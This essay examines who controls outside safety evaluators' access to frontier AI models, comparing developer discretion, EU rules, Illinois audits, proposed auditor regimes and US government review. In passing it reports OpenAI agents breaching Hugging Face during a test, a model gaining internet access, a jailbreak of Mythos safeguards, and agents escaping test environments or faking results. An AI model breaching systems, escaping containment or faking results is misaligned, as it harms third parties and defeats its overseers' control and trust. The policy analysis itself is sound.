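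Hugging Face detected the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI's security alert came three days later, and OpenAI connected its agents to the intrusion on 20 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI did not know about the breach for a week. OpenAI already had software that checked models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI believes the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

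The test used reduced safeguards. OpenAI later found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in this test when they ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. Removing those safeguards is dangerous whether the people running the test work for OpenAI or for someone else.

No outside evaluator was running the test, and METR and Redwood investigated only afterwards. The incident therefore supports the premises about dangerous models and weak controls, but not the claim that outsiders are the source of the risk. In a smaller failure later, an OpenAI research model gained limited internet access, after which the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

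Developers also have to trust their own employees. TechSpot reported that authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer on 9 October and accused the engineer of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI had seen no sign that anyone had accessed model weights. Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. The arrest doesn't prove that anything leaked, and if the allegation were true, the device would have threatened confidential conversations more than model weights.

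Cathedral's disputed entry into Anthropic's business systems is another reason to doubt that information is safe just because it stays with the developer. These cases don't make outside evaluators any safer, but they weaken the argument for moving dangerous tests in-house. Moving a poorly contained test from an outside evaluator to a developer with equally poor containment doesn't make the public safer.

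### Why the cases do not give a breach rate

METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The count can't show how risky outside access is, because nobody has published how many engagements ended without a problem.

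Suppose two organisations suffer a breach in a year. The breach rate is 4% if 50 organisations had similar access, but 0.1% if 2,000 did. Assuming that breaches are independent, the chance of at least one breach in a year among 20 new organisations is about 56% at the higher rate and 2% at the lower. News of two breaches could therefore justify either stopping an access programme or expanding it, depending on how many organisations had access.

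Undisclosed breaches make the count even less reliable. METR published its account about five months after its key was stolen. The earliest of Anthropic's incidents at Irregular happened in April, but Anthropic discovered them in July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to look. The two affected organisations it could reach had not noticed the incidents. A spy who copied weights would want to keep the theft secret, and might leave less evidence than an agent that publishes software.

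Defenders of outside access can't rely on the lack of known cases either. None of the incidents described here involved the theft of a closed model's weights through a safety evaluator, but a short clean record doesn't rule out a serious risk. Even if 30 evaluators had each kept such access for a year without a breach, the true yearly breach rate per evaluator could still be as high as about 10% at the usual 95% confidence level, assuming independent and equal risks.

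Of those involved in these cases, only METR and some of the researchers approved for LLaMA resemble the groups that usually ask for safety research access. The worker in the Mythos case worked for a contractor, Irregular sells security testing, and the UK AI Security Institute is a government body. A small academic team might have weaker security than these organisations, or might need much less dangerous permissions. The cases are therefore more useful for identifying controls to fix than for estimating the risk from the next applicant.

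### How OpenAI changed outside testing

On 4 August OpenAI announced a review of its work with outside testers. The review would cover how the company identifies risky evaluations and handles requests for internet access or reduced safeguards. OpenAI also planned to set expectations for isolation, login details, monitoring and when testers should stop. These changes could have made access harder to get.

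In September OpenAI published priorities that offered assessors more access in some respects. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), it wanted them to examine the evidence behind its safety claims and test its safeguards with grey-box access. It also promised to open its models to scrutiny earlier in development. Developers would have time to fix problems before assessors published them, and could ask for redactions.

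OpenAI embedded four organisations in November: Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce. The last two study the internal workings of models. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists arrangements that include a secure on-site environment and procedures for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. An on-site environment reduces evaluators' need to keep sensitive data on their own systems, where METR had its near-miss in May.

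The complaints about evaluators' access concern what OpenAI promised and hasn't fully provided. No evaluator appears to have said publicly that it lost access because of OpenAI's review. Sam Altman pledged employee-level access in September, but NPR found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the programme and its choice of assessors but argued that it did not meet Altman's pledge.

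The evaluators' silence is weak evidence that they lost nothing, because they still depend on OpenAI's goodwill. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes one expert as saying of AI companies, "you have to stay on their good side."

The clearest new restrictions came from the testers. Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a better way to contain them, according to Semafor. The UK AI Security Institute said it would require a specific justification for internet access and tighten its network controls. These precautions make another incident less likely, but they can also make tests less informative. A real attacker can use the internet, so a model that fails without it might succeed with it.

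## Moving the decision from developers to law or an outside body

OpenAI, Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute all changed their testing after the summer's incidents, but developers still decided who could test their models. Critics of this arrangement usually want a law, a regulator or another outside body to decide instead. Several governments have tried versions of this, and the results vary widely, partly because a law can require an independent examination but still let the developer choose the examiner.

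### Six tests for any gatekeeper

The objections to developer discretion suggest six questions to ask about any replacement:

1. Who selects the outsiders?
2. Who pays them?
3. Are the criteria public?
4. Does a refusal need reasons, and can anyone overturn it?
5. Who controls publication?
6. Who answers for security if an outsider leaks something?

A law that moves the decision to a regulator without moving any of the responsibility for losses may replace too little access with too much. This point is easy to neglect because it favours the developer. Suppose that admitting an evaluator is worth 10 to the public and brings an expected loss from leaks of 4, so admission is worthwhile. A developer that gets 2 of the benefit and bears 3 of the loss will refuse. A regulator that takes credit for the findings and bears none of the loss will admit this evaluator, but it will also admit one whose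 expected loss is 12, which exceeds the benefit.

### The European Union's code and the Commission's powers

The EU's AI Act puts duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed the code, but Meta refused. Signing is optional because companies may show that they comply with the Act in other ways.

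Under the Code's safety chapter, signatories must have independent external evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to the company's own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one it has already assessed. It can also go ahead without one if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. It must then treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

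The developer still picks the evaluator and judges who is qualified. The second exception makes sense while evaluators are scarce, but a developer could set its standards very high and use the exception to avoid outside evaluators altogether. A public call for evaluators would at least leave a record of who had applied.

The Code's terms are better for outsiders once a model is on the market. With some exceptions, signatories give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They publish the criteria for choosing among applicants and promise not to retaliate against good-faith testing, which is something like a safe harbour. They normally can't block publication of a finding for more than 30 business days. The three-person team in Lisbon could apply, but the developer would write the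 criteria and score the application, and the Code provides no way to appeal a rejection.

The European Commission has a separate power that doesn't depend on the developer's choice of evaluator. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 and 92 it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access through an API or other technical means, including source code. The Commission must state the legal basis, purpose and reasons for each request for access. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can challenge the fine in court.

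This is full adversarial accountability access, but it belongs to the Commission, which can use it when a company's documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk. Researchers have no right to make the Commission use it. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* adds that AI companies are reluctant to give the Commission's AI Office access because it is a regulator. The Commission can now fine companies that refuse.

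### Illinois and its annual audits

Illinois went further than other American states in July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires independent audits. California and New York already had laws that make large developers publish their safety frameworks, and DLA Piper (2026) finds the three laws very similar apart from the audits. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

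The developer still picks the auditor under the Illinois law. Each year, it must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement starts on 1 January 2028 and applies to frontier developers that earned more than $500 million in the previous year (Latham & Watkins, *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, 2026). The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. For a company with revenue of $10 billion, the larger fine is 0.03% of a year's revenue, or a hundredth of the EU's maximum.

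The law does require an auditor, which most developers' safety frameworks do not. According to the official summary in LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the law also sets rules on the auditor's access and on reporting and publishing the results. These rules would make it harder for a developer to restrict an audit and then advertise it as a full one.

However, the audit mainly checks compliance, and the developer writes much of the standard it is audited against. A company must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, so an honest auditor could report full compliance with a weak framework, much as the pymetrics auditors took the four-fifths rule as given. Annual audits may also be too slow. Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 between June and November 2026, so one audit could cover several versions of a model, some already out of use.

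Congress may replace the state laws before the first audit takes place. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* reports that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan have drafted a bill that would require independent audits. The bill would also override local laws on AI development, which could include the one in Illinois.

### Researchers' right to platform data

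The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to giving outsiders a claim in Hohfeld's sense. It covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, a researcher who wants internal data applies to a national regulator, usually in the country where the platform is based. The regulator checks that the researcher belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, discloses the project's funding and can keep the data secure. If the project would help people understand a systemic risk in the EU, the regulator orders the platform to provide the data.

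The platform doesn't pick the researcher. It has 15 days to ask for a change to the request, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if providing them would seriously endanger the security of its service or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest an alternative, and the regulator decides within another 15 days. The researcher must publish the results free of charge.

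The results have been slow to arrive. The route to internal data opened only on 29 October 2025, after the Commission had settled the detailed rules. A simpler part of Article 40, on publicly visible data, had applied for longer, but platforms resisted that too. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made researchers go through burdensome procedures that often left them with partial or unreliable data. In December 2025, two years after opening an investigation into X, it fined the company €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data, including by banning them from collecting it automatically.

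Article 40 gives researchers data about a service but doesn't let them run experiments on a closed AI model. A version for AI developers would still be a large improvement for the Lisbon team, since a regulator would judge the team's application and the developer would have to explain any objection. The security ground for objecting would cause more trouble than it does on social media, because a developer could raise it against almost any request for deep access. But the duty to suggest an alternative could be very useful, because a developer that refused to hand over activations might have to offer to run the team's code on its own servers.

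| Test | EU Code of Practice | Commission's own evaluations | Illinois audits | Digital Services Act, Article 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects | The developer | The Commission | The developer | A national regulator |
| Who pays | The developer or the evaluator's funders | The Commission | The developer | The researcher's funders |
| Public criteria | The developer's own, for testing after release | Grounds for an evaluation are in the AI Act | The auditor must be independent | Set out in the Act |
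| Refusal | No appeal for a rejected evaluator | The developer risks a fine if it refuses | The developer need not hire any particular auditor | The platform must give one of two grounds, and the regulator decides |
| Publication | The evaluator, after a limited delay | The Commission | The law sets the rules | The researcher must publish |
| Security | Mostly the developer | The Commission and its experts, once they have the material | Mostly the developer that hired the auditor | The researcher, who must show that the data will be safe |

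The two arrangements that require a developer to organize outside examinations also let it choose the examiner. Where a public body chooses instead, access is limited to occasional investigations or to data. None of the four arrangements gives an independent safety researcher a right to study the inside of a closed model.

### Auditing as a profession

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 paper led by Miles Brundage, proposes leaving the work to private auditors but regulating them more closely. It recommends that auditors examine whole companies, including their internal use of AI, their security and how they make safety decisions. Examining one model can miss a danger that comes from how the company uses it.

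The paper grades audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence a reader can place in the conclusions:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly speak only about a particular system. The paper recommends this level as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
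- AAL-3 would have the auditor take still less for granted and cover more of the company's systems and processes. It isn't yet feasible.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out any significant deception by the company. It isn't feasible yet either.

A company might claim that its monitoring catches nearly all harmful actions by its internal agents. To test this claim at AAL-1, an auditor might attack the monitor in an environment the company had set up. At AAL-2, the auditor might also read incident logs, interview staff and look for agents that the monitor didn't cover. At AAL-4, the auditor would have to establish that the company wasn't hiding a group of agents somewhere else. OpenAI's investigators made a similar check of how complete their evidence was, but only for one message board.

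A published level would give readers some idea of how likely an audit was to miss a flaw. It would be less useful for judging the auditor's leniency, since two auditors with the same access can differ in how hard they look. The paper therefore also proposes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that inspects accounting firms. It would be a nonprofit with government-approved standards and the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

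Under this proposal, companies would generally hire their own auditors, but standard contract terms would stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor. If those terms required a public record of every engagement, a company could not hide a bad report and secretly commission another. Auditors would set their own measures instead of only confirming the company's, and would state the conditions under which a finding holds, so that the finding would lapse when the model changes. They could give full reports to the company's board, and in some cases to regulators, and publish a redacted version.

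Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that would probably do these audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they know the work well but also have an interest in the demand for it. The shortage of auditors is a harder problem, because a strict accreditation scheme could leave only the groups that developers have already given access. The paper calls for the supply of auditors to grow quickly without losing quality, which would be difficult even if developers gave newcomers the access they need to learn.

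### Paying evaluators from a common fund

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, propose that developers pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. The leading companies were spending between $19 billion and $100 billion, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million, about what a large listed American company pays for its financial audit.

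They illustrate the danger of direct payment with the collapse of the energy company Enron in the early 2000s. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, also earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. Paying assessors from a pool weakens this pressure. An assessor that gets 60% of its income from one developer may have to close if it publishes a damning report and the developer ends the contract. If five developers contribute equally to a pool that pays the assessor, the pool would lose a fifth of its money when one leaves, and the assessor could probably carry on.

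A developer could still leave a voluntary fund after a bad report, and others might follow. A law that made contributions compulsory would prevent this. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum start the fund and an independent nonprofit run it. The Forum is the developers' own association, so the nonprofit's independence would matter a great deal. Koivula and Tlaie also want assessors to rotate between companies after a set period, which should reduce inspectors' leniency towards companies they know. However, a departing assessor takes away some knowledge of the company's systems.

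The fund's criteria could also recreate the advantage of well-connected groups, because Koivula and Tlaie would require assessors to have a record of testing AI systems for flaws and strong internal security. Paying assessors from a pool also doesn't give them access to a developer's systems. Koivula and Tlaie say that assessors must have sufficient access, but the fund would still depend on the developer, or a law, to provide it.

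### Washington becomes the gatekeeper

In June 2026 the US government began making decisions about access that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. It used a voluntary programme and a compulsory order, which had different legal bases.

President Trump created the programme on 2 June with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, agencies were to develop a classified process for measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency would decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered". Developers could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and work with the government to select those partners. Nothing in the order authorises compulsory licensing or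 gives anyone a right they can enforce in court.

The Commerce Department issued the compulsory order ten days later, in a letter dated 12 June. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that the order, a ban on foreign nationals, had led Anthropic to shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every customer. Safety researchers lost access too.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the letter's legal basis novel and uncertain. Commerce used its power to tell a particular company, confidentially, that it needs a licence for certain exports. American rules can treat the release of a technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable sees only the answer, not the weights or the code. Commerce could reply that a foreign laboratory might copy the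 model by distillation. The essay points out that export rules don't take this kind of possibility into account for ordinary software, which people can also reverse-engineer with enough effort. It notes that a lawsuit of 23 June made a similar argument.

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI released GPT‑5.6 Sol to only about 20 customers, all approved by the administration (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI said this kind of process should not become the long-term default. Both Anthropic models were back by 1 July, and a week later the government cleared GPT‑5.6 for a broad launch.

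The government kept its influence over who got restricted models. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak now needed government approval. CNBC cited two people familiar with the matter, and the White House said participation was voluntary.

That description is hard to accept at face value. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that OpenAI agreed to the government's request just after seeing what happened to Anthropic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, comes to nearly the same conclusion. The label also has legal consequences. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* (Heath, 2026) argues that the executive order relies on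 broad presidential discretion and seeks to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. A truly compulsory licensing system would probably need an act of Congress.

### The government's security reasons

The government had a serious reason to act in June. Anthropic had judged Mythos 5 too dangerous for general release without Fable's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon then reportedly found a jailbreak that bypassed those safeguards and gave access to cyber skills that Fable was supposed to block. If outsiders could easily bypass the safeguards, Anthropic had in effect released the model it was trying to withhold. The Center for AI Safety makes this point, and even the Center for American Progress accepts that the restriction may have been legitimate.

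Anthropic replied that probably no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks and that Fable's safeguards were better than any before them. Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those posed by other publicly available models, including Chinese ones. Stamos is also an executive at an AI security company, so he wasn't disinterested, but his finding was specific and the government could have answered it in public.

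The restriction was also poorly matched to the danger. A jailbreak works equally well for American and foreign criminals, but the letter separated users by nationality. Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in specific countries, including Russia and China, then applied the restriction to people from everywhere. It didn't explain which military uses it had in mind. These are reasons to doubt the order's design, but they don't show that officials should have done nothing about a model whose safeguards might have failed.

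There are also good reasons for a classified threshold. If the government published its tests, a hostile state would learn which abilities American officials feared most, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* accepts that the trigger for a review could be public or classified. It argues that either kind should only identify which models need a closer look, and that those models should then be tested for dangerous abilities and checked for later changes.

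### Which objections return

The need to keep tests secret doesn't explain why the procedure is secret too. The administration finished its framework for reviewing models on 1 August, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished in September. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* describes companies as eager to become trusted partners and people outside the administration as confused about the programme. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) notes that the public still doesn't know which models the framework covers or who has access to it. Anthropic at least named some of Glasswing's partners and explained why it had chosen organisations of that kind.

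The entrenchment objection also applies to government review. The White House previewed the framework to selected technology companies, and Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that smaller and open-source developers were largely left out. More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked for the framework to be published, arguing that secrecy strengthens the biggest companies because they can prepare for a review whose rules their competitors haven't seen.

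A public gatekeeper can also have conflicts of interest. The director of the National Security Agency sets the threshold for covered models, and the Center for AI Safety cites a *Financial Times* report that the agency uses Mythos in cyberattacks. An agency that wants to use a capability may judge it differently from one whose only job is to limit the danger. Trump has suggested that the government could own stakes in leading AI companies. The government was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's decision to call it a national security risk, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* observes that this history makes it hard to tell whether the June order came from concern about safety or dislike of the company. Outsiders had the same difficulty judging the motive for Anthropic's limit on AI research.

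Access from the government is at least as easy to lose as access from a developer. Anthropic had no warning of the Commerce letter and lost two products on the day it arrived. The Center for American Progress also worries about favouritism. It imagines an administration secretly making the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and refusing the Democratic National Committee. Nobody has reported anything like this. But if it happened under unpublished rules, the Democrats might never learn that they had been eligible, and because the developer and the government select partners jointly, each could blame the other.

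The strongest parallel is in publication. In June officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main federal testing unit, to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the executive order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises *The Wall Street Journal*'s reporting, says the instruction came amid concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. That concern is a good reason to leave methods out of a report, but it doesn't obviously justify withholding whether a model passed.

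The centre has since changed its name, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that in November it still wasn't publishing and had no permanent leader. Two former officials said that the administration had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring more prominence and money to the centre, whose budget of $10 million a year is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress its findings. If the White House could veto the centre's reports, the centre would have the same problem as an evaluator whose reports a company can veto.

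The government is no more accountable for security failures. Under the executive order, an agency that receives a model must meet confidentiality and cybersecurity requirements. But the order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer couldn't sue under it if the agency let the model leak.

Citizens have remedies against a government that they lack against a company, but those remedies have worked slowly. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework under freedom of information law. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that officials then declined to hand over key documents. Representative Trahan complained of a system with "No law. No process. No oversight."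 Several senators have also asked for information.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to write those rules. Its proposal would let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, but would require disclosure and court review, and perhaps let Congress overrule the decision. On access, RUSI similarly asks for published criteria for what triggers a review and what makes an organisation a trusted partner. It also asks whether a cybersecurity review needs at least 30 days or whether that was just the period the two sides could agree on. The EU's rules show that a government can demand access to a model and state its grounds in a public law. The United States could keep its benchmark questions classified and still publish who can apply for access, how long a decision takes and where to appeal.
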